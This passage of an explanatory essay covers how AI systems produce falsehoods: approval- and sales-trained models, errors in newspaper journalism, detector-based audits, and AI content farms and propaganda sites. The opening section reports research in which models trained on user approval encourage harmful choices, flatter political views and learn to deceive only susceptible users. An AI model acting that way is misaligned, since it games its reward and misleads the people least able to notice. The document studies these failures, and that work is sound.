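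In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) offer some reasons why results differ. They trained 11 models on simulated user approval and measured harmful encouragement and political flattery, both closely related to falsehood. Half of the simulated users approved of advice that was bad for them. Larger models exploited these users less when acting as life coaches, but more when acting as general assistants or answering political questions.

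The number of candidates compared also matters. Williams and colleagues' earlier method collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a rare harmful reply could enter training if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared only five replies to the same prompt, which mostly reinforced what a model already tended to say. Williams and colleagues also found that models learned to target susceptible users and behave properly with others. This resembles the 2021 forecast that systems would deceive only the people least able to notice.

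### From simulated audiences to real ones

Simulated audiences let researchers hold the facts constant, run thousands of trials and check every claim against its source. These experiments can show that selecting text by a score that gives no weight to truth is enough to produce more falsehoods, but not how often this happens in a real market, where customers may know better, return the product, warn others or sue. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise made-up claims. They also suggest that a language model playing a customer may prefer text in its own style.

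El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, which closely matches the simulated gain. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, but weak evidence that falsehoods caused it, because GPT-4o had flagged only 2.6 percent of the trained model's descriptions as false. Even if all of those had won, most of the gain would have come from something else.

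Simulations may also become more realistic. If shoppers send AI assistants to compare products, a sales model's real audience will be a language model, as it is in the simulation.

Facebook provides evidence from a deployed system. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. Meta, Facebook's owner, had records of adverts that differed only in their wording. From these it trained a scoring model to predict which wording would get more clicks, and then trained AdLlama to maximise

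predicted appeal − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length)

where β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The distance term keeps the new model's writing close to that of the model it started from, and the length term discourages long adverts. The formula has no term for truth.

In a ten-week trial in 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had AdLlama, a writing model trained on clicks, got 6.7 percent more clicks per view than those who had a model trained to imitate good adverts. The trial does not show whether false claims became more common, because the analysis centred on clicks, views and the number of adverts created. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to use and could edit them, so they could have removed false claims.

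### Who is responsible

Operators who tell a model to persuade people, without saying how, fall between a propagandist who asks for a fake report and a news site that trains a model only to get clicks. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied such an instruction with 2,012 people who each chose an e-book. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time when they used an ordinary search page that ranked those books near the top, and 26.8 percent of the time when they used a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, the figure was 61.2 percent. This influence is easy to trace because it came from a written instruction.

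Text selected for clicks, sales or votes can be false without anyone having given an instruction to lie. Evans and colleagues therefore assign responsibility by the cause of the falsehood, whether or not anyone intended it. Their scheme covers negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

- The developer is responsible if the falsehood is mostly due to building a system that does not reliably aim at true statements. The shop assistant in *Machine Bullshit* would be an example if a company released it after training it only on customer satisfaction.
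- The operator is responsible if it instructed the system to say false things or otherwise caused it to. This covers the propagandist, and also a shop that takes a sound model and retrains it on sales alone.
- If an outside source misled the system, the falsehood was probably not negligent, and nobody using the system should be penalised. AP's false Netflix story fits if AP had good reason to trust its data supplier.

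The exemption for outside sources does not apply if there was no good reason to rely on the source. In that case the developer or operator is at fault, and neither can avoid blame by feeding misleading information to its own system. If the source was itself an AI system, that system may have stated a negligent falsehood.

It is harder to draw the line between developer and operator when one company supplies a model and another retrains it. Evans and colleagues suggest basing it partly on any explicit agreement between the two. A developer can also limit what operators do with its models. OpenAI, for example, rejected El and Zou's attempt to retrain GPT-4o-mini through its service because the job involved election content. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

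## How false statements get into newspapers

A newspaper puts people between the software and the reader. Reporters gather material from sources, someone writes a draft, an editor checks it, and the paper publishes it and corrects mistakes found later. Machine errors get in through sources and drafts. Whether they reach readers depends on editing, which newspapers developed to catch human mistakes.

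### Sources that were wrong or did not exist

The *Los Angeles Times* had a program called Quakebot that turned earthquake alerts from the United States Geological Survey into short reports. In June 2017 it reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, California, that had actually happened in 1925. Scientists were correcting the earthquake's location in the survey's records, and the change set off a new alert. As with AP's false Netflix story, the template worked properly on bad data. Journalists in Los Angeles would have known that no earthquake of that size had just happened about a hundred miles away, but Quakebot relied only on the alert.

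Language models have made it easier to invent a human source. Reporters often find experts through services that pass their questions to people who want publicity. One such service, Qwoted, removed "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, because her details were false (Waugh, 2026, *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*). She had appeared in the media more than 30 times in recent months. The trade publication Press Gazette could not verify that she existed, and its analysis suggested that AI had generated her photograph and much of her advice. Her online profiles all led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits.

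The invented person can also be the journalist. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such cases in *AI in journalism*. In 2025, *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed articles by a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard. *Wired* discovered the deception when the name on an invoice did not match. The *Mississippi Free Press*, a non-profit news outlet, also discovered from a mismatched invoice that it had published a machine-written column by an invented author. Commissioning editors sometimes spot these writers before publication, but at both *Wired* and the *Mississippi Free Press* the text had passed an editor.

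Real people also send reporters text that a machine wrote. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran an AI-text detector on the longer quotations in about 30,000 articles. It flagged at least one quotation in 1,376 articles and classified 71 percent of those as otherwise human-written. One flagged quotation, in the *Calexico Chronicle*, was a statement about a grant for planting trees at schools. A quotation like this is not false if the person approved it, but the reporter may not know that a machine wrote it.

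### Errors in the draft

In 2026 the *New York Times* printed a remark that Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, had never made. The reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, had used an AI tool that summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Erroneous AI* (2026) reproduces the editor's note, which says the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". If the summary was fair, the invented quotation would have matched Poilievre's known views, so an editor who knew Canadian politics would have had little reason to doubt it.

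CNET, a technology news site, began publishing financial explainers drafted by an AI tool in November 2022, with human editors reviewing each one. After the website Futurism pointed out errors, CNET checked all 77 articles and corrected 41. One had stated that $10,000 in a savings account at 3 percent interest would earn $10,300 in the first year. It would actually earn $300, and because $10,300 is the correct balance at the end of the year, an editor reading quickly could easily miss the error.

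### Why editors miss them

A low error rate per claim still affects many articles. Suppose a draft makes 40 factual claims, each with a 1 percent chance of being false, and the errors are independent. The share of drafts with at least one falsehood is then

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about a third. If editors caught three quarters of the false claims, the rate per claim would fall to 0.25 percent, but about 10 percent of articles would still contain a falsehood. Real errors often come in clusters, for example when a model invents several quotations from one meeting. The same number of errors would then affect fewer articles.

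If 1 percent of the claims in a language model's draft are false, an editor reads 99 true claims for each false one, and the false one is as well written as the rest. An editor can ask a human reporter where a doubtful claim came from, but a language model's answer to that question may also be invented. In a template story, the editor could trace the claim to a cell in a table. With a language model's draft, someone has to find the evidence for each claim again. If that took two minutes per claim, 40 claims would take 80 minutes.

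In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes using AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the wording of his book on AI and truth. The book still came out with 26 faulty quotations after five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. By his account, obvious errors such as dead links and quotations with no source were easy to catch, but some errors that read smoothly survived. He also believes that AI altered some quotations during the editing. If so, text could become false after someone had checked it.

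Newspapers create the same risk when they use AI to rework finished stories. McClatchy, an American newspaper company, has a tool that rewrites its journalists' articles for different audiences. The company tells staff that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 its *Sacramento Bee* used the tool on a story about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. According to CJR, one sentence in the new version mixed up the experiences of different women. The original reporters reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. A McClatchy executive responded that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had the line changed because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses it meant.

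Some false statements are printed because nobody checks them. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist, although the authors named were real. A freelance writer had produced the list with AI and had not checked it. It arrived in a supplement from an outside company, King Features, and the newspaper treated the supplement as finished work, so its newsroom did not review it. Searching for the titles would have revealed the problem in minutes.

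The problem at Quartz, a business news site, is volume. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories*, counted at least 52 articles under one byline on October 8, 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Most of the site's AI-assisted articles were rewrites of other sources. One person handling all 52 in an eight-hour day would have about nine minutes to choose, write and check each one. Waugh estimated the output at about 20,000 words a day, or just under 400 words per article. Nobody has measured Quartz's error rate, but as an illustration, if each article made 20 claims and 1 percent of them were false, the site would publish about ten false statements a day.

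### After publication

A correction depends on someone noticing the error and on the newspaper admitting it. The *New York Times* published an editor's note. The *Sacramento Bee* removed the disputed line without a note, so a reader who saw the first version would not learn of the change. CJR calls the removal an apparent violation of McClatchy's policy.

A false statement is harder to correct once it has been copied, as with AP's Netflix story. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* also printed the supplement with the invented books. Russell and colleagues found 16,580 articles in their sample that duplicated or closely resembled others, most often because newspapers had reprinted agency stories. A false statement in an agency story can therefore appear in many newspapers, each of which has to publish its own correction.

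### How much newspapers use AI

Lists of scandals cannot show how common machine-written news is, because they contain only the cases that somebody caught. Russell and colleagues tried to measure it directly. Between June 15 and September 15, 2025, they collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers and ran each one through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed, a combined figure of about 9.1 percent. It labelled the rest human-written. The table shows how the combined figure varied.

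| Articles | AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Religion | 5.3% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

A minority of small newspapers with very high shares of flagged articles accounted for most of the gap between small and large papers. The median share was 2.9 percent among the smaller papers with known circulation, compared with 1.8 percent among the 24 largest. Detected AI use also varied by owner. It was above 15 percent at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, which own chains of newspapers, and below 1 percent at Hearst.

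About four fifths of the flagged articles in other languages were in Spanish. This high figure is probably not due to the detector mistaking newspapers' machine translations of human-written English stories for AI writing. Russell and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 translate 300 articles into 12 languages, and translation usually made an article look less machine-written. Other translation software might behave differently.

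National newspapers used more AI in their opinion pages than in other articles. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.6 percent of opinion articles in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7 percent of other articles. In 2022 it had flagged only 0.1 percent of their opinion articles. Most of the flagged authors were guest writers, including politicians, executives and scientists, so the text came mostly from outside the newsroom, as it did with the invented freelancers. Regular columnists were rarely flagged.

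Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven told readers about the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under stated conditions and two prohibited it. The researchers also followed ten reporters who had several flagged articles and were chosen for their heavy use of AI. The share of these reporters' articles that used AI rose from about zero before 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, and none of the ten disclosed it. Newspapers have some incentive not to disclose AI use, since readers tend to find articles less credible when they are labeled as AI-written.

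### How the detector works

All these percentages depend on Pangram. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes it as a neural network trained on pairs of texts. The human-written texts came from a pool of about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier, before machine-written text was common. A language model wrote counterparts to documents in the training set, with closely matching content. Because both texts in a pair covered the same subject, the network had to learn differences in how people and models write.

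They then ran the partly trained network over the rest of the human text and collected the documents it mislabeled as machine-written. They added these to the training set, along with new machine-written counterparts, and trained the network again. This concentrates the training on human writing that looks most like a machine's, to reduce false accusations.

Pangram divides an article into passages and scores each one. NeurIPS (2026), an AI research conference that used a later version to screen submissions, describes passages of 250 to 350 words, which the software flags if they score above 0.75. Pangram labels an article "mixed" if it flags some passages and classes others as human.

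A flagged passage can still contain human writing. When NeurIPS switched to shorter passages of about 100 words, the share of papers with at least 90 percent of their text flagged fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent. Part of that drop probably occurred because the detector missed more machine-written text in shorter passages. In a test with ten samples, the software never flagged text that AI had only proofread or lightly edited. The "mixed" label therefore suggests that AI did more than proofread, but it cannot show whether a reporter had AI rewrite a paragraph or invent one.

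### How often the detector is wrong

Bradley Emi and Max Spero wrote the technical report for Pangram Labs and, with six others, the newspaper audit. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits when a study finds a lot of undisclosed AI writing and when that study treats its product as reliable. Independent tests therefore matter more than the company's own claim of one false positive in 100,000 news articles.

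In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages, including 300 news articles, and on machine-written counterparts. They declared no financial interest in the subject. Pangram was the most accurate, and on medium and long passages it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse. Russell and colleagues cite the study's false positive rate for Pangram as 0.08 percent. They also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost no newspaper writer could have been using ChatGPT, and it flagged five (0.1 percent).

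With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector would wrongly flag fewer than 190 of the 186,507 articles. It flagged 17,059, so about 1 percent of the flagged articles would be false positives.

The "mixed" label may be less reliable than the "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. The "AI" label was wrong for at most 0.1 percent of essays each year, but counting "mixed" as well raised the error rate to between 1.4 and 2.8 percent. Even at 1.4 percent, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 2,600 newspaper articles, more than a third of all those labelled mixed. The test on old opinion articles is better evidence for the audit, because essays are a different kind of writing and were tested with a later version of the software. Still, the 5.2 percent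 of articles labelled AI-generated is a safer figure than one that includes mixed articles.

A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98 percent of Pangram's "human" labels in a sample of 1,000 articles but with only 78 percent of its "AI" labels. If GPTZero was right in every disputed case, the AI-generated share would fall from 5.2 to about 4.1 percent. But GPTZero may have missed some machine-written text.

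Detectors also miss some AI text when the writer tries to disguise it. In a 2026 test by the research organisation Epoch AI, Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages and caught all 297 passages that models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models imitated an author's style after reading five samples, Pangram missed 10 percent of the passages. A reporter who gives a model old articles to copy could avoid detection in the same way, so the audit's figures may be too low. They also describe the summer of 2025. The project's website (AI News Audit, 2025) now includes articles up to June 2026 and new scores for the older ones from a newer version of Pangram.

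### Are the machine-written articles less accurate?

A detector can suggest whether AI wrote an article, but not whether the article is true. Russell and colleagues manually reviewed 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones, which gives their ratio of 8.2. If each article made 40 independent claims, these results would imply that about 1.3 percent of claims were false in the AI-labelled articles and 0.13 percent in the human-labelled ones.

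Many of the errors would be hard for an editor to notice. An article in the *Santa Fe Reporter* gave the wrong expiry year for a government programme, 2030 instead of 2027. In the *Suncoast News*, most of the quotations from a county meeting did not match the transcript, although many were close paraphrases. The *Advocate-Messenger*, in an article about its own history, stated that it printed five days a week, when it prints twice a week.

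The difference is too large to be chance, but the ratio is imprecise because it rests on only five human-labelled articles with errors. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20. Russell and colleagues do not report who reviewed the articles or whether the reviewers knew the labels, and people who expect errors may look harder for them. AI-labelled articles also came more often from small newspapers, which may have fewer people to check facts, whether a person or an AI writes the draft.

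The review also counted any factual inaccuracy as a hallucination, including some that a person may have made. One example was the claim that 52 percent of adult women in the United States are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure is 19 percent. The sentence begins "We know that", which reads like a speaker's words, so the newspaper may have accurately quoted someone who was wrong. Reviewers could better estimate how much AI adds to the error rate by comparing articles from the same newspapers, on the same subjects, without knowing which ones used AI.

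### The case for automation

Automation can also produce accurate news that nobody would otherwise write. Most of the earnings stories AP added with its template system were about companies it had not been covering, and AP traced very few published errors to the algorithm. Quakebot could publish a first report within minutes of an alert, at hours when few journalists were working. A template can turn one national dataset into a separate story for every town in it, which no local newspaper could afford to do by hand.

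Some of the AI use found in the audit may have similar benefits. Weather had the highest rate of AI use of any subject, and weather reports restate data that an editor can check. Advance Publications, whose weather coverage was 81 percent AI-generated or mixed, discloses that it uses AI for these reports. Spanish-language articles may bring local news to people who would otherwise get little of it. McClatchy similarly argues that its rewriting tool gives journalists more time for original reporting because they don't have to produce alternate versions of a story, though this is true only if checking the machine's version takes less time than writing one.

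These arguments are strongest when the software works from reliable data and the newspaper can trace each statement back to it. They are weaker when a language model writes articles based on other publications' stories. Quartz can publish 52 articles in a day, but if most of them are rewrites, other outlets have already done the reporting, and each rewrite can introduce a new mistake.

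## Websites that publish machine-written text without editors

Quartz at least has a person who is responsible for its articles. Thousands of other websites publish machine-written news that nobody reads before it appears. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, calls them AI content farms. They publish large amounts of text, do not disclose that it is machine-written, and look like the work of human journalists. Many exist only to earn money from advertising, and some spread propaganda.

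### How the business works

An old web address is often worth more to an operator than a new one, because it may still have visitors and a place in search results. In WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, Nebojša Vujinović explains that he began buying established sites, such as that of a closed restaurant, because attracting readers to a new one was hard. Other operators imitate the addresses of well-known outlets. DoubleVerify's *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* lists addresses that differ by a few characters from those of ESPN, CBS News and BBC Sport.

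The next step is to fill the site, for example by having a language model rewrite other outlets' stories. A reporter at the technology news site 404 Media paid $365.63 for an automated site that published dozens of rewritten articles in a week. As far as the reporter could tell, the articles were accurate.

Another method starts from a title that people are likely to click on. *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026) describes a network of more than 200 sites whose operators accidentally left their instructions to the AI models in the pages' code. The software inserted a title and a slide count, and the language model wrote a slideshow to match. The operators told it to put the most shocking points first, stir up fear or anger in every paragraph, and tell readers something they had not heard before. The sample headlines were about medical symptoms, such as a sore that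 will not heal. The operators asked for accuracy in their instructions for trivia quizzes, but not in those for articles. A model that has to list 56 different warning signs of one illness may well run out of true ones and add false ones.

Readers come mostly from search engines and social media. French operators concentrate on Google Discover, a feed on Android phones and in Google's app that recommends articles based on a person's past searches and activity. Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, reports that early operators sold video lessons on how to get articles into Discover. Some sites instead earn money by linking to clients' websites so that search engines will rank the clients higher.

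Advertising pays for most of the other sites. When someone opens a page, software auctions each advertising space in a fraction of a second. Advertisers bid for a certain kind of reader and may never see the page where their advert appears. MIT Technology Review's *Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money* (2023) reported that more than 140 major brands were advertising on unreliable AI-written sites. Google served 90 percent of the big-brand adverts found there.

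### What an article costs and earns

Nagornov and colleagues put the cost of the slideshows at 4 cents a slide. The longest had 56 slides, so one article cost up to

56 × $0.04 = $2.24

Each slide could carry eight adverts. Google News Initiative's *Estimate your Ad Revenue Opportunity* gives a benchmark of under $5 per thousand views of an automatically placed advert, for a well-run business. A site full of slideshows probably earns less. The number of visitors an article needs to pay for itself is

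cost of the article ÷ (pages per visitor × adverts per page × income per advert)

*Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025), an audience study of machine-written French sites, reports figures that work out to about 2.5 pages per visitor per day. If each slide counts as a page, one visitor sees 20 adverts. The two lower rates in the table are assumptions.

| Income per thousand adverts | Income per thousand pages | Income per visitor | Visitors needed to recover $2.24 |
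|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $40 | 10 cents | 23 |
| $1.00 | $8 | 2 cents | 112 |
| $0.25 | $2 | 0.5 cents | 448 |

At the middle rate of 2 cents per visitor, an operator who paid a writer $50 for the same article would need 2,500 visitors to recover the fee. Recovering the cost of a site that took $365.63 to set up would require about 18,300 more, but the operator can spread that cost over thousands of articles.

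An independent estimate gives a rough check. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* reports that one group of advertising-funded networks drew over 2 million visits a month in early 2026, and that DoubleVerify estimated a single network could earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Even if one network had received all of those visits, $200,000 a year would come to nearly a cent per visit.

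None of these figures depends on whether the article is true. An operator who paid an editor to spend ten minutes checking each slideshow would probably spend more on checking than on making the slideshow, and would gain nothing unless readers or advertisers noticed the difference.

### Counting the sites

NewsGuard classes a website as an AI content farm if it meets three criteria:

- AI produces a substantial portion of its content.
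- The site does not clearly disclose this.
- An average reader would assume that human writers or journalists produced the content.

*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's public tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, adds a fourth criterion, which is strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. This would exclude a newspaper that hides its use of AI but edits the results.

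NewsGuard published its first count, of 49 sites, in May 2023. Harvard Chan School's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* explains that analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, then used text-classification software to confirm that AI had written most or all of each site. The search could find only sites whose operators had carelessly published those phrases. NewsGuard now uses Pangram, the detector used in the newspaper audit, to flag likely sites, and its analysts remove the false positives.

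The tracker listed 3,006 sites in 16 languages when it was last updated on March 17, 2026. NewsGuard said that the total had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Even at 300 a month, it would pass 5,000 before the end of 2026. If the total only slightly more than doubled over the year, it grew by about 125 a month on average, so the rate must have risen sharply. Some of that rise may have come from better detection, since NewsGuard announced the count and the new detection system together.

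The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who co-wrote the audience study, has found far more sites in one language. His list grew from 70 sites to more than 4,000 by July 2025. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the list had passed 15,000 a year later and that fewer than 300 operators ran most of the sites. Manach includes sites that are only partly machine-written, so his total is not directly comparable with NewsGuard's. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that NewsGuard's figure is a minimum, and NewsGuard itself has said the true number is likely much higher (The Decoder, *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*).

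Outsiders cannot easily check either list. Manach keeps his list secret because operators move to new addresses when somebody exposes them. NewsGuard sells its data to AI companies and to advertisers, who use it to avoid the sites. It therefore benefits if the problem looks large, as does DoubleVerify, which sells similar protection. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, complains that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. That complaint is about NewsGuard's judgement of reliability, which is not one of the criteria for a content farm.

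Those criteria leave out some sites that work in much the same way. We News, which covers more than 100 Canadian cities, has AI personas as its editor-in-chief, "Gordon Halloway", and its Quebec correspondent, "Geneviève Tremblay". The site labels their profiles as AI-generated. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) reports that a detection company classed just over 200 of Tremblay's articles as machine-written and found they were rewritten from outlets such as the CBC and the *Montreal Gazette*. The Canadian Press found its own stories among the sources, and an email it sent to the site's contact address bounced.

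Because We News discloses its use of AI, it probably fails NewsGuard's second criterion. But a reader who follows a link to one article may never open the author's profile, and a label doesn't make the article accurate. Disclosure also doesn't help the original publishers, since We News can still draw readers with stories that other people paid to report.

### How many people read them

NewsGuard's total counts every site equally, regardless of audience. Krug and Manach measured readership using data from Médiamétrie, a French audience-measurement company that automatically records the browsing of a panel of 20,000 people. They started with 251 sites Manach had identified that had ranked among the 1,000 sites Google Discover recommended most.

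In October 2025, these sites had 15.7 million visitors, or 24.5 percent of people in France. If they had been a single news site, it would have ranked eighth in the country. Daily use was much lower than that suggests:

| | News sites | Machine-written sites |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors per day | 17.3 million | 1.7 million |
| Pages viewed per day | 170.8 million | 4.4 million |
| Time per visitor per day | 11 min 14 s | 1 min 15 s |
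| Time per page | 68 seconds | 25 seconds |

Multiplying visitors by time spent gives about 36,000 hours a day on the machine-written sites and 3.2 million on news sites. About a quarter of the population saw a machine-written site during the month, but people spent only about 1 percent as much time on these sites as on news sites.

Of the sites that the panel visited, 87 percent had fewer than 250,000 monthly visitors each, while a few had more than 2 million. People aged 65 or over made up 43 percent of daily visitors to these sites, compared with 35 percent of daily visitors to news sites. Most visitors (84 percent) also visited a news site on the same day.

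Of all visits, 77 percent came from Google and 10 percent from Meta's services. Google's share may be lower for machine-written sites in general, because Krug and Manach picked sites that did well on Discover. For the same reason, adding the thousands of sites outside the sample might not increase the total audience much.

### From a false story to its readers

In October 2025, a content farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the Super Bowl if the Puerto Rican rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola was not a Super Bowl sponsor. The page carried adverts from companies including AT&T, Expedia and YouTube, which probably did not know they were paying to appear beside an invented story.

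NewsGuard documents the spread of another false story, a claim by the content farm CitizenWatchReport that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and then large social media accounts in the United States shared it. A reader could then see the story several times without visiting the content farm, and might take the repetition for confirmation.

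False stories can also move from these sites into ordinary journalism. Manach told Waugh that human journalists had picked up a false French report that cars over ten years old would soon need an annual inspection. Google Discover also recommended other invented stories in France, including claims that banknotes would be abolished and that the government planned to take money from savings accounts for the war in Ukraine.

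### Political operators

Propagandists can run the same kind of site without needing to make a profit. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 content farms it has identified, or about 12 percent, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. The Pravda network, another pro-Russian group of sites, seems aimed more at chatbots than at readers.

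The best evidence on what AI does for propagandists comes from DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. The site had helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress repeated its claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

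After the exposure, similar sites appeared under names such as the *Chicago Chronicle* and the *Miami Chronicle*. The *New York Times* and the BBC linked the network to John Mark Dougan, a former sheriff's deputy from Florida who had moved to Moscow. Dougan has denied running the sites. Invented local newspapers suit this purpose because readers elsewhere cannot easily tell whether a city has a newspaper by that name.

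Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 articles from the website DC Weekly, dating from April to November 2023. The site changed its methods on about September 20, which allowed a before-and-after comparison. Until then it had copied articles almost word for word, mainly from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and the Gateway Pundit, an American far-right site. Afterwards it used GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Some pages contained leftover notes from the model, including one about the article's critical view of American support for Ukraine. The operators also used a model to score possible source articles for importance.

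Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues left the two months before the site adopted AI out of this comparison, because the site had slowed down then and including them would have exaggerated the rise. They cannot rule out that the operators also hired people or changed their plans. Copying an article takes almost no time, so the gain probably came less from faster writing than from having more articles to choose from. With a model to add the slant, the operators could use stories from outlets that did not share it.

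To measure range, Wack and colleagues had software sort the site's vocabulary into 28 topics and estimate the share p of each article that belonged to each topic. They then calculated the entropy of each article,

H = −Σ p log p

which is zero if the whole article is about one topic and rises as the article mixes more topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 percent. With natural logarithms, an article split 92 to 8 between two topics scores about 0.28, and one split 83 to 17 scores about 0.46.

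This measures the mixture of topics inside each article, so it is weak evidence about the range of the whole site. A site that published one article on each of the 28 topics, with no overlap, would score zero. The separate topic scores are more informative. The average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 could explain part of these increases, but both remained after Wack and colleagues adjusted for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

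The researchers tested persuasiveness on 880 American adults, using ten articles about Ukraine from each period. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Participants who read articles from either period agreed more with the main claims than those who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and credibility ratings were almost identical. With only ten articles from each period, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but a large loss of quality is unlikely. The operators more than doubled their output with little apparent loss of persuasiveness.

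Most of DC Weekly's output was rewritten news, which Wack and colleagues think served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that a few carefully prepared fabricated stories would seem credible. A count of false statements on such a site could therefore be low even when the site is doing what its operators want.

A fake local news site does not always need many stories. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported on sites of unknown origin in American congressional races. One of them, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published only 16 stories, all about the same candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), so one person could have written them all without AI.

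### Shutting the text out

Advertisers can avoid paying for space on these sites by using a list such as NewsGuard's. NewsGuard supplies its list to the platforms that buy adverts automatically, and their software skips any auction for space on a listed site. This works only if most buyers use such lists. If half of them did and the price of an advert fell from $1 to 50 cents per thousand views, the slideshow in the example would need 224 visitors instead of 112. A new site also earns money until somebody lists it.

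The advertising exchange Index Exchange said it prohibited sites made only for advertising, and its competitor PubMatic said it was removing them from the packages it sold. But in 2024, Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members' ads* found a site that met the industry's definitions of such sites and carried adverts sold through both companies.

Search engines can do more damage to the business because they supply most of the readers. In 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*, Google said it does not focus on whether a person or an AI wrote an article. Its rules do forbid content made mainly to manipulate search rankings. This policy is sensible because it allows an accurate automated weather report, but it requires Google to judge the publisher's purpose.

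In July 2025, Google told Waugh that its systems kept the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. Three months later, the French sites had 15.7 million visitors, most of whom had just been on a Google service. Both can be true if the few articles that get through reach many people. Google can also remove a site altogether, and We News appears to have vanished from its search results. But an operator who owns hundreds of web addresses can carry on with the others.

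Wikipedia is stricter and bans text because a model wrote it. Researchers at Princeton University found that about 5 percent of 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 were AI-generated. In August 2025, the site's volunteer editors adopted a faster way to delete suspected machine-written articles. In March 2026, they banned using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use a model to correct their own writing or to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

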